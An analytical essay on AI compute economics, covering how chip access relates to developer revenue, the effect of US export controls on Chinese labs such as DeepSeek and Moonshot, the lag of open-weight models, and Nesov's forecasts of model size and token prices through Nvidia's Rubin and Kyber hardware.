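Even complete revenue figures for all five companies would be weak evidence of whether companies with more compute earn more revenue. With five companies, a standard test of whether two rankings agree is significant at the usual 5% level only if the rankings match perfectly. With two companies, the rankings match half the time by chance. OpenAI led Anthropic in both compute and revenue at the end of 2025, but only in compute by the third quarter of 2026, so whether the two rankings matched depended on the date.

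Epoch AI also chose these companies for having the most compute. The list would leave out any company that earned a lot with few chips, as well as the many that had few chips and failed. The sample can therefore show that large amounts of compute don't guarantee sales, but not how much compute a company needs to compete at all. All five had hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents, so that minimum could be high.

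Cause and effect are easier to trace at Anthropic than at the other companies because its revenue rose so fast. Its annualized revenue went from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In April it signed deals with Amazon and Google for several gigawatts of capacity and added CoreWeave as a supplier, and in May it agreed to rent Colossus 1. It raised $65 billion from investors in late May. In Epoch AI's account, revenue and the investment that followed it are how Anthropic and OpenAI can secure a larger share of the world's chips. Anthropic could afford the compute only because customers already wanted its product, though the compute then supported further growth.

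This sequence depends on a market where companies can rent chips quickly. Anthropic owned hardly any hardware, and Tully found that its capital spending in the first half of 2026 was just $482 million. OpenAI also rents most of its compute. As long as other owners have chips to spare, a company with a popular model can outbid others for capacity within months, so an early lead in compute is worth less than it seems. Epoch AI estimates that the hourly price of AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and thinks demand from Anthropic and OpenAI was the likely cause. Anthropic plans to replace its short-term rentals with dedicated data centers, which it calls Anthropic Direct.

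Chips may not always be available to rent. At the end of 2025, the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic between them used 15% to 20%. Epoch AI works through a simple case in which the two start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Well before then, one of them could grow quickly only by taking chips from the other, and a company that had secured capacity early would have an advantage that its rival couldn't overcome by renting. Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments make more sense as a way to secure that capacity than as a forecast of next year's sales.

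Compute could also become more important if AI systems take over more of the work of improving AI. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as making this its core business plan and warning that the company would lose to its rivals if the plan failed. In the filing's first amendment, Anthropic added that it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". A laboratory whose researchers are mostly people can make up for having fewer chips by hiring better researchers. If programs running on chips did most of the research, a company with more chips would have more researchers and should make better products. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in 2026 came before any such change, so it is a poor guide to what would happen afterward.

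## Export controls: what happened to developers cut off from the best chips

Since October 2022, the US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China on national security grounds. The controls are the closest thing to an experiment on the value of compute, because they limit a Chinese developer's access to chips regardless of how well its products sell.

Nvidia first responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links between chips. The US banned it a year later, and Nvidia then made the H20, which does far fewer calculations per second. Chinese companies could also rent the best Nvidia chips in other countries, but since 19 November 2026 large clusters in overseas data centers have required a US license. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) puts the threshold at roughly 750 H100s, less than a thousandth of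 what Anthropic probably had at the end of 2025.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the American share of the AI compute delivered worldwide since 2022 at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%. But comparing the two countries' developers doesn't isolate the effect of compute, because they also differ in their funding, their home market and how far foreign customers trust them.

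### DeepSeek's chips and launches

DeepSeek has been unusually open about its chip shortage. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's only difficulty was the ban on advanced chips, and that money had never been one. According to its technical report, the company trained DeepSeek-V3 with 2,048 H800s on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual formula for training compute. Nesov assumes that GPT-4 used six times as much compute, and the best American models of 2024 used 60 times as much.

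DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and within a week its chatbot topped the free downloads in Apple's American app store. The company limited new sign-ups, blaming attacks on its servers. In February it stopped selling credit to developers for almost three weeks because it lacked server capacity. When sales resumed, it introduced discounts of up to 75% overnight in China. Like Anthropic's peak-hour limits a year later, the discounts suggest that the chips were fully used during the day.

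A few days later, DeepSeek published an account of one day's traffic. Serving V3 and R1 to all its users took an average of 1,814 H800s. Renting that many chips at $2 an hour each would have cost about $87,000 for the day, and if every user had paid R1's prices, DeepSeek would have taken in about $562,000. Actual income was much lower, because the chatbot was free, V3 cost less than R1 and night-time users got a discount. DeepSeek also moved some of the machines to research at night.

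The shortage may therefore have been partly a choice. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a House panel had found DeepSeek using "tens of thousands" of Nvidia chips, some of them restricted. The panel was presenting DeepSeek as a national security threat, so it may have overstated the number. But even 10,000 chips would have been more than five times the number DeepSeek used to serve its customers that day.

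The controls probably did more to delay DeepSeek's next large model. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed to complete a run and gone back to Nvidia. DeepSeek kept improving V3 in the meantime. In its V3.2 report that December, it said the model had narrower knowledge than the leading closed models because of a smaller training budget. This is better evidence that compute limits quality than most company statements, because a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product.

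DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, 15 months after R1. It said it could serve very little of the larger version, V4 Pro, because it lacked high-end chips, and that the price should fall sharply once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems shipped in quantity. V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens, 12 times as much as the smaller V4 Flash. Within days, DeepSeek offered V4 Pro at a 75% discount. A company already using all its chips gains nothing right away by cutting its price, so either the shortage was milder than DeepSeek had implied or it wanted new users more than income.

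### Why many Chinese models had about a trillion parameters

Nesov interprets the design of these models as a response to two shortages. The first is a shortage of training compute, which determines how many active parameters a developer can use well. For V3's training budget, his formula gives 68 billion active parameters at 8x sparsity and 48 billion at 30x, where he doubles the ratio of training tokens to active parameters. V3 has 37 billion. The small budget therefore accounts for most of the gap between V3 and the 530 billion that Nesov calculates for an American model of the same year.

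The second shortage is memory. Extra experts add hardly any arithmetic, so a developer that lacks the computing capacity for more active parameters has reason to keep adding inactive ones until its servers are full. An eight-chip server of the H100's generation can hold about a trillion parameters in a 4-bit format, and several Chinese models came close to that size. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion, Z.ai's GLM-5 has 744 billion, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 has a trillion. Moonshot released later versions of K2 in the 4-bit format, and their parameters take up nearly 600 of the server's 640 gigabytes.

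This explanation fits DeepSeek badly. DeepSeek spreads V3's experts over dozens of servers, and to reduce the traffic between them, it trained the model to use experts on at most four servers per layer for each token. A developer that doesn't try to fit its model into one server has no obvious reason to stop at a trillion parameters. MiniMax's M2 is far smaller than that, with 230 billion parameters.

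By the summer of 2026, the models were no longer clustered around one size. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 has 2.4 trillion and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai designed its next flagship, GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion. At about 4.5 bits per parameter, GLM-5.5 would need 1.7 terabytes of memory, which is too much for a B200 server but fits easily in a B300 server, which has 2.3 terabytes.

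Nesov's explanation could still hold if the ceiling rose with the memory of eight-chip servers. But US rules keep the B300 out of China, so these must be servers that developers rented abroad or that foreign hosts own. If the hosts' machines set the limit, Chinese developers were designing for their users' hardware as much as their own, as Meta did with Llama 4.

Z.ai also tried to get by with less memory. In November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. According to The Business Times, Z.ai claims that a new design lets the model match others with 2 to 3 trillion. If that is right, the design has about the same benefit as tripling a server's memory. But Z.ai made the claim while its larger model was late, so it had a strong incentive to present the smaller one as an adequate substitute.

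### How far behind the models are

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so comparisons of open and closed models are a fair guide to what developers with few chips can achieve. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag between each major open-weight release and the first public closed model that had scored as high on an index from Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December its lag was 93 days, because another 29 days had passed without a better model from Moonshot.

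Other researchers used different tests. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives an average for the best open-weight models since January on the firm's own index of general ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks models can complete, using data from the evaluator METR. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* both test hacking ability.

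| Source | What it compares | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | General index, Amazon's Ergo | December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General index, average of the best models | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
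| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The general measures probably understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers can train on material that resembles a public test, deliberately or not. As Raschka points out, closed companies may also have had equally good models for some time before releasing them.

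The measured gap also depends heavily on the choice of model and index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, 9.8 months behind closed models. On Raschka's index, R1, released a month later, was only 130 days behind. R1 added reasoning, which OpenAI had introduced only in September 2024, so it was compared with a much more recent closed model. The smaller gap doesn't mean that DeepSeek caught up by five months in four weeks.

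Over the longer run, the gap between Chinese and American models seems to have narrowed while the controls were in force. Mahmood (2026) told a House committee that Epoch AI estimated Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, which is longer than any of this year's general measures of the gap. V3 was trained with about a sixtieth of the compute that Nesov assumes for its American contemporaries, and was still less than a year behind.

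Amazon is a useful comparison because it faces no chip controls. Ergo was 175 days behind when Amazon released it on 1 December, nearly three times Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag at release. If access to chips determined the quality of open-weight models, Ergo would have had the smaller lag. But American companies are an imperfect control group, since those with the best models have reason to sell them rather than give them away. In October, Meta launched Muse Wonder, a closed model, and three days later released the weights of another model, Muse Spark Open (Patience, 2026, *Patience on AI*).

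### Rented chips, smuggled chips and copied answers

Chinese developers never completely lost access to the best chips. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center for Alibaba. Moonshot agreed to pay $150 million for access to Blackwell chips in Indonesia but later canceled the deal. At November's price of $7.19 an hour for a B300, that sum would have rented about 2,400 chips for a year. Pearson (2026), in *China Gets Restricted AI Chips Via Smuggling, House Panel Says*, reported a House panel's claim that China also uses "sophisticated smuggling networks". The lag of three or four months is thus the result of incomplete controls, and complete ones might have produced a longer lag.

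The November rule will test this. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, people familiar with the matter told reporters. Slower releases would lengthen its average lag even if each new model came out as close to the leaders as K3.1 Pro did. A model that starts two months behind is five months behind on average if its successor comes out after six months, and eight months behind if the successor takes a year. Minor releases in between would reduce both averages, and a weaker successor would increase them.

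This forecast comes from anonymous sources and appeared when the rule was a week old and had shown little effect. But the sources are on the side that would have to do without the chips, and the forecast concerns compute alone. Most other reports of delays mix the effect of the rule with that of a simultaneous campaign against distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers.

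OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at detecting and blocking distillation. The News International reports that Anthropic had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November. One of The Business Times' sources blamed the delay partly on these defenses and thought the chip rule could push the launch into 2027. GLM-5.5 was therefore already in trouble before the rule could have had much effect.

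In October, DeepSeek's researchers estimated that without distillation, their lag behind the best American models would grow to about nine months, from three to six. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, went further and attributed much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. Anthropic and the committees stand to benefit from that conclusion, but DeepSeek's researchers had nothing to gain by overstating their dependence on distillation.

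Distillation makes compute look less important than it is. A developer that trains its model on the answers of a rival's model benefits from the compute used to train that model, but its own training budget doesn't include that compute. V3's small budget is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that clever design can replace chips. DeepSeek's designs do save compute, as the matched training of V3.1 and V3.2-Exp showed, but the lag between companies doesn't show how much of the catching up came from those designs.

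### Prices

Chinese developers have consistently charged less than American ones, although the difference has changed. The table gives list prices at launch, except for the last row, which applies the 30% that Mozilla calculated in September to the price of Claude Fable 5.

| Model | Launch | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | December 2024 | $15 | $60 |
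| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | $0.55 | $2.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | $5 | $30 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | $0.95 | $4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | $1.74 | $3.48 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| Best open-weight model, September 2026 | – | About $3 | About $15 |

R1's output cost one twenty-seventh as much as that of o1, the OpenAI model it most resembled. In September 2026, the best open-weight model scored two points below Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis' index at just under a third of the price, and three points below the leading closed model at 60% of the price. The price gap narrowed partly because the newest Chinese models are much larger than R1. The House committees also concluded that Chinese developers had begun to charge for what they used to give away.

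These developers charge low prices for tokens even though scarce chips should make them expensive. Their models have few active parameters and small KV caches, which make each token cheap to produce, and Epoch AI guesses that Moonshot sells at close to cost. A task can still be expensive at a low price per token, because a weaker model may need more tokens or more attempts. But Mozilla found that either kind of model was good enough for tasks that would take a person less than eight hours.

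### American users and missing revenue

The House committees' report, published on 20 November 2026, describes how three American companies use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, spending at least $5,000 on each. It could replace most of them easily, but replacing one would take about six months. The third company is Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, according to Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026).

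Three companies are too few to show how common this is. The committees found that Chinese models were already widely used across the American economy, but that much of this use was hard to track. Traffic at Fireworks, an American company that hosts open-weight models, is an indirect measure. In August, SemiAnalysis put it at 40 trillion tokens a day, more than a third of the traffic Google had reported for all its products. Fireworks also hosts models from outside China, so only part of this traffic goes to Chinese models.

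Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer. The income from an open-weight model goes to whoever owns the chips that run it. The gap between usage and revenue is therefore wider for these developers than for OpenAI, which shows advertisements to its free users.

The available revenue figures for Chinese developers are small and old. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, and MiniMax published theirs when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax had revenue of $53.4 million in the first nine months of 2025, mostly from consumer apps, and Zhipu had about $27 million in the first half. Anthropic's revenue was $1.38 billion in the third quarter alone. DeepSeek's calculation for a busy day in February 2025 works out to about $205 million a year, but only if all use of its models had been paid. All these figures predate the much better models of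 2026.

The difference can't be attributed to chips alone. Running Qwen on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China, so a company like Airbnb might have refused a hosted service from Alibaba even if Alibaba had plenty of chips. Open release may also be a way around the shortage, because it lets a developer reach users through other companies' hardware. The House committees see it as a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state money, to make other countries dependent. Either motive would lead to open release, and achieving either aim would not show up as revenue for the developer.

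The effect on American companies' revenue may be larger. Patience argues that open-weight models limit what closed developers can charge, regardless of the open models' market share. A customer that can run Kimi on rented chips can use that option to bargain for a lower price, even if it stays with Claude. Some buyers still pay closed developers much higher prices. Nathan Lambert, who follows open models closely, wrote in his newsletter, Interconnects, that he pays for the most intelligent model even though open ones have improved.

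Lambert argued in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) that the future of open models depends more on economics than on ability, because only real revenue attracts further investment. On that view, developers that give their models away would struggle to pay for large clusters even if the United States lifted all its export controls.

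## Forecasts: what the next chip generations would make possible

Chinese developers have to design models without access to some chips. Even developers who can buy any chip on the market have to plan for hardware that isn't on sale yet, because customers will run a model on the chips in use a year or two after its developer chooses its size. Nesov has therefore extended his calculations to 2031.

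A new chip generation can let a provider serve larger models, reply faster, cut the cost of each token or afford longer inputs. Each gain depends on a different mix of hardware improvements.

| | More memory | Faster memory | More arithmetic | More chips linked together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model at a given speed | Little, unless it is also faster | Yes | No | Yes |
| Speed of each reply | No | Yes, for large models | Little | Yes, until the delays between chips outweigh the gain |
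| Cost of an input token | Only by storing earlier input for reuse | No | Yes | Little |
| Cost of an output token | Some, through larger batches | Yes | Little | Yes, for models with many experts |
| Length of input (context) | Yes | Yes | Some, by making prefill cheaper | Yes |

Nvidia's Rubin rack has 72 chips and 20 terabytes of memory, the same as the GB300 rack, but its memory is 2.75 times as fast. It can read all of it in 13 milliseconds instead of 36, so by Nesov's method an operator can chain four racks instead of using only one. This raises the size of the largest model that can run at 80 tokens a second from 20 trillion parameters to 83 trillion. A Rubin rack can't store more conversations than a GB300 rack, but it reads each one faster, which makes long inputs cheaper.

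### How Nesov's earlier forecasts turned out

Late in 2025, soon after Google released Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, Nesov wrote that models with several trillion parameters had just become practical, but only for those two companies. OpenAI would have to wait until enough GB200 and GB300 racks were running, later in 2026.

The order of releases partly fits. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and put Fable 5 on general sale in June, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September at the same price as Fable 5. But OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5 in April, and if Epoch AI is right that it is much larger than the 1-trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6, OpenAI may not have had to wait that long. Epoch AI also estimates that Blackwell chips made up most of OpenAI's compute by the end of 2025, but that estimate doesn't separate racks from eight-chip servers. Google's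 case is the least clear, since Gemini 3 Pro's price of $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens doesn't suggest an unusually large model.

Nesov's own figures also include an exception, Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. He put it at 3 trillion parameters and thought xAI had trained it inefficiently because the company hadn't had racks for long enough. A year later, Moonshot, which US rules barred from buying racks, released the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3. Companies without racks could evidently build and sell such models, though with some loss of speed. Nesov also expected OpenAI to respond to Google and Anthropic by soon releasing a version of GPT-4.5 with much more reasoning training, but it never did.

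Nesov's view of the racks has changed twice. Earlier in 2025, he described the small size of scale-up systems as a "bug" that Blackwell racks had fixed and that shouldn't return. Nvidia had designed a 256-chip system for the H100, but in practice everyone bought eight-chip servers. He suggested that few customers had needed larger systems until models began writing long chains of reasoning.

By the end of that year, he expected the problem to return. Models trained on 2026 hardware would ideally have about 30 trillion parameters, and Nvidia's chips couldn't serve them efficiently until late 2028 or 2029. In the 2026 forecast, he still expected the 2027 model to have 30 trillion parameters, but calculated that Rubin racks could serve one nearly three times as large. The later calculation uses chains of four racks and 4-bit parameters, which probably accounts for much of the change. Because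 the estimate of what a rack can do changed so much within a year, later estimates also need wide margins of error.

Whether Blackwell fixed the problem permanently depends on sparsity. At 8x sparsity, Nesov's 2026 model has 10 trillion parameters and fits easily. At 30x, the same training compute would require about 28 trillion, slightly more than two GB200 racks can serve at his target speed. Nvidia doesn't seem to think linking 72 chips is enough. In March 2026, it presented plans to link 576 Rubin Ultra chips and 1,152 chips of the later Feynman generation across several racks, according to Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*. But larger systems also make replies faster, so the plans don't prove that Nvidia expects much larger models.

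### From 10 trillion to 240 trillion parameters

Nesov starts from electric power. He assumes that a leading developer trains its 2026 model on 300 megawatts of chips, its 2027 model on 1 gigawatt and its 2028 model on 3 gigawatts, out of about 10 gigawatts that it would have by the end of 2027. That total is in line with OpenAI's internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, which Epoch AI cites.

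| Year of model | Training compute (operations) | Sparsity | Active parameters | Total parameters | Largest model the systems could serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 8x | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion | 20–27 trillion |
| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 8x | 3.8 trillion | 30 trillion | 83 trillion |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 30x | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion | 442 trillion |
| 2029 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 30x | 22 trillion | 650 trillion | 1,700 trillion |
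| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 30x | 48 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 2,900 trillion or more |

For the 2028 row, Nesov uses 240 training tokens per active parameter instead of 120, because a sparser model needs more data. Dividing 2 × 10²⁸ by 6 × 240 and taking the square root gives 3.7 trillion active parameters, which need about 900 trillion training tokens. He assumes that developers will have only 200 trillion different tokens, perhaps half of them text, so they fall short by a factor of 4.5. He splits this factor evenly, so the developer trains on the same data 2.1 times and gives the model 2.1 times as many active parameters, or 7.9 trillion. At 30x sparsity, the model has about 240 trillion parameters in total.

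By this estimate, servers in 2024 had too little memory for the model size that training compute justified. Nvidia's planned 2028 systems could serve a model nearly twice as large as training compute and data justify, so memory would no longer be the limit. The shortage of data makes models larger, because developers add parameters to make up for missing text, and customers pay for those parameters with every token.

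Training compute rises only 15-fold from 2026 to 2028, so the 24-fold increase in size is less dramatic than it sounds. Nesov guesses that higher sparsity doubles the benefit but a lack of data removes some of it, leaving the equivalent of about 20 times the training compute. He compares the expected gain in ability over those two years to the step from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Mythos 5, which Anthropic released less than nine months apart.

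### Rubin has arrived, but the next rack may be late

Rubin racks are already in use at five cloud providers, according to Blackwood (2026) in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*. Nvidia announced in November 2026 that it had shipped the racks but didn't disclose how many. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that they brought in $20 billion in their first quarter. That was about 19% of Nvidia's data center revenue, close to the 20% given in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*.

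The 2028 forecast depends on the next step, a chip called Rubin Ultra in a new rack called Kyber, which links 144 chips instead of 72. In July, SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber had slipped to 2028 (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). The Next Web's *Nvidia's Kyber AI rack slips to 2028* reports that the rack is late because Nvidia can't yet mass-produce the large circuit board that joins its trays. According to 龙, in *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, the board has 78 layers, and replacing it would take more than 20,000 copper cables.

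The same article relays further setbacks. Nvidia dropped a planned stopgap of two existing racks placed back to back after cloud companies objected to the odd design and the maintenance it would need. It also canceled the version of Rubin Ultra with four processor dies (the separate pieces of silicon in one chip) and kept a two-die version with about half the performance. The 576-chip system, which joins eight racks by optical links, may also arrive late or in small numbers.

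*Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) reports that Nvidia denied the delay and that suppliers in Taiwan expected little effect on its plans. In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said Rubin Ultra was still due in 2027 and Feynman in 2028, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to sell Rubin Ultra chips in the existing type of rack, so the chip could arrive on schedule even if Kyber is late.

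The rack matters more to model size than the chip's release date does. Nesov assumed a Kyber rack full of four-die chips. The table below follows his method, with the added assumption that a two-die chip has half the memory of a four-die chip.

| System | Memory per rack | Largest model on a chain of four racks |
|---|---|---|
| Kyber, four-die Rubin Ultra | 110 TB | 442 trillion |
| Kyber, two-die Rubin Ultra | 55 TB | 221 trillion |
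| Existing rack type, two-die Rubin Ultra | 28 TB | 111 trillion |
| Existing rack type, Rubin | 20 TB | 83 trillion |

Only the canceled design would serve the 240-trillion-parameter model at 80 tokens a second. With the existing type of rack, the model would need a chain of nine racks, and each user would get at most 48 tokens a second at full memory speed, about as fast as Claude Opus 4.7. At the 30% of peak memory speed that Epoch AI inferred from benchmarks, the limit falls to about 14, close to the corrected estimate for GPT-4.5. If SemiAnalysis is right, a company in 2028 could therefore have a model that it can train but can't serve at a comfortable speed, as in early 2025.

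Nesov's forecast for 2027 is much safer. Even at 30% of peak, a chain of two Rubin racks could serve a model with 41 trillion parameters at a little over 40 tokens a second, and the model he forecasts has only 30 trillion.

A delay at Nvidia would help companies with other chips. SemiAnalysis said AMD's MI500X and Google's TPUv8i might link more chips than Rubin Ultra, and The Decoder also sees a timing advantage for AMD and Google. Nesov had already expected that Google's current chip, Ironwood, could serve models of 30 trillion parameters by late 2026 or early 2027. But Ironwood doesn't support Nvidia's 4-bit format, and a model stored in 8 bits takes about twice the memory.

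An advantage in chips lasts only as long as competitors can't rent the same ones. Anthropic uses both Google's and Amazon's chips, and its April agreement with Amazon aimed to bring 1 gigawatt of Trainium capacity online during 2026. OpenAI has also signed cloud contracts with Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI, so it may not have to depend on Nvidia's racks.

### How soon a new chip matters

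Fast-growing developers soon have fleets made up mostly of new chips. OpenAI's compute, counted in H100-equivalents, grew about fourfold a year, so about three-quarters of it was new at the end of each year. Blackwell could therefore become most of OpenAI's compute by the end of 2025, the chip's first full year on the market.

Rubin won't make up all the new capacity in its first year. If a fifth of a developer's new compute were Rubin, close to its share of Nvidia's sales in the first quarter, Rubin would be 15% of the fleet after a year. If half were Rubin, it would be nearly 40%. Either share could be enough to serve one flagship model, since less than a third of what Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to serving all its customers. So Rubin should affect what companies can sell during 2027.

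Chips also take time to install. Epoch AI assumes that one quarter passes between a chip's sale and its first use, and allows for two. CoreWeave reported about three months in May 2025 and "within weeks" by the end of that year. According to Kerravala, Rubin went into production at the largest cloud companies in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell took.

Rubin uses the same basic rack as the GB200, so the first Blackwell racks are a better guide to Kyber than Rubin's quick start. They drew about 125 kilowatts each, when most data centers allowed 12 to 20 per rack, and SemiAnalysis described overheating, leaking coolant and trouble with power delivery. It considered most of these problems minor and blamed the reduced shipments mainly on the design of the Blackwell chip. A Kyber rack would draw about 600 kilowatts by Nesov's figure, so data centers would have to adapt again.

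Nesov once expected only a fraction of the Rubin Ultra systems to be running in 2028 and the bulk in 2029. He later assumed that companies finish enough of a buildout within a year of a system's release, which moved his date up to 2028. If Kyber arrives only in 2028, his older date of 2029 is the better one, and may still be too early.

Older forecasts are easy to misread because Nvidia changed how it numbers its racks. SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia would count dies instead of whole chips from Rubin onward, so the first Rubin rack would be called NVL144, but Nvidia shipped it as NVL72. In Nesov's 2025 posts, "NVL576" means a single Kyber rack of 144 four-die chips, while in 2026 the name refers to eight racks of 72 chips.

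### What the 2028 model might cost

Nesov estimated a price for the 240-trillion-parameter model by assuming that Mythos 5, which costs $10 per million input tokens, has 1.3 trillion active parameters, like his 2026 model.

1. The 2028 model has 7.9 trillion active parameters, so each token takes about six times as much arithmetic.
2. A Rubin die does 17.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, compared with 5 quadrillion for a GB200 die, or 3.5 times as many.
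3. A Rubin rack draws 225 kilowatts and a GB200 rack 140. If a gigawatt of data center also costs 20% more, an hour on a Rubin die costs about 1.9 times as much.
4. Arithmetic on Rubin is therefore 3.5 ÷ 1.9, or about 1.8 times cheaper. Six divided by 1.8 is 3.3, which turns $10 into $33.

Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens on Mythos 5, and keeping that ratio gives $165 per million.

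SemiAnalysis' estimates of hourly cost for the two chips support the third step. Its early measurements are a little less favourable to the fourth, because in them tokens from Rubin are only about 1.5 times cheaper at ordinary speeds. At that ratio, the prices would be about $41 and $200. Nvidia may also charge more, since Shilov reports that rising costs led the company to revise its pricing for the fiscal year that begins in early 2027.

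Other corrections lower the price. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, and starting from that price gives $27 for input and $134 for output. Nesov also thinks that Anthropic may keep more than 70% of the Mythos 5 price as gross margin. At exactly 70%, a million input tokens cost Anthropic $3, and the same number would cost about $10 to serve with the 2028 model. A company under pressure from competitors could sell the model for not much more than Fable 5 costs now.

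The output price is the weakest part of the example because Nesov didn't calculate it from the hardware. With long inputs, the cost of output depends mostly on reading the KV cache. He expects the cache to grow no faster than the square root of the active parameters, or about 2.5 times. Rubin's memory is 2.75 times as fast at 1.9 times the hourly cost, so at the same input length, output tokens would cost only about 1.7 times as much as today. Nesov expects companies to keep output at about five times the input price and use the difference to allow longer inputs.

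These costs also assume full batches. By Pope's rule, a model at 30x sparsity needs about 9,000 requests in a batch, almost four times as many as at 8x. A company with few customers would pay far more per token, so the model would favour companies that already have a large audience.

### Whether customers would pay

At $33 per million input tokens and $165 per million output tokens, the lawyer's question about a forty-page contract, with 25,000 tokens of input and perhaps 1,000 of output, would cost 99 cents, compared with 30 cents on Fable 5. A law firm would hardly notice the extra 69 cents if the answer were better. Agents use far more input. The median request in SemiAnalysis' recorded coding-agent sessions has 88,000 input tokens, which would cost $2.90 without a discount for repeated input. Accenture's cap of $29 a month would cover ten such requests, and a session contains many.

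Companies have charged similar prices before, for Mythos Preview and GPT-4.5. OpenAI soon replaced GPT-4.5 with a cheaper model, and the same could happen to the 2028 model. A smaller model built on the same research would probably follow soon, and customers could keep the largest one for the hardest work. Nesov's calculation covers what a company could afford to offer but does not estimate how many tokens customers would buy at that price.

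The price of the most capable models has fallen so far. Nesov's forecast implies that it will rise about fourfold by 2028, from the $8 that Anthropic now charges for Mythos 5.2. A company would need a clearly better model to get customers to accept that increase.

### Changing the assumptions

Small changes to the inputs affect the forecast for the 2028 model much more than uncertainty about any chip does. The table shows Nesov's calculation with one assumption changed at a time.

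| Assumption changed | Active parameters | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion |
| Sparsity of 8x instead of 30x | 9.4 trillion | 75 trillion |
| Twice as much unique data | 5.6 trillion | 170 trillion |
| Half as much unique data | 11 trillion | 330 trillion |
| A third of the training compute | 3.5 trillion | 100 trillion |

The forecast depends most on sparsity. At 8x, the 2028 model would fit on four ordinary Rubin racks, so a delay to Kyber would hardly affect it. It would also cost about 20% more per input token, because it has more active parameters, and would probably be weaker. Nesov expects developers to move to 30x once they have the memory, because extra inactive parameters add little to the cost of a token. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 are already slightly above 30x, but he says Chinese developers chose high sparsity because they lacked compute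 for more active parameters. Nvidia, which makes its own chips, built Nemotron 3 Ultra with 550 billion total and 55 billion active parameters, a sparsity of 10x, according to Raschka. Sarkar and colleagues found that real clusters favour less sparse models, which is further evidence against a move to 30x, though their models were far smaller.

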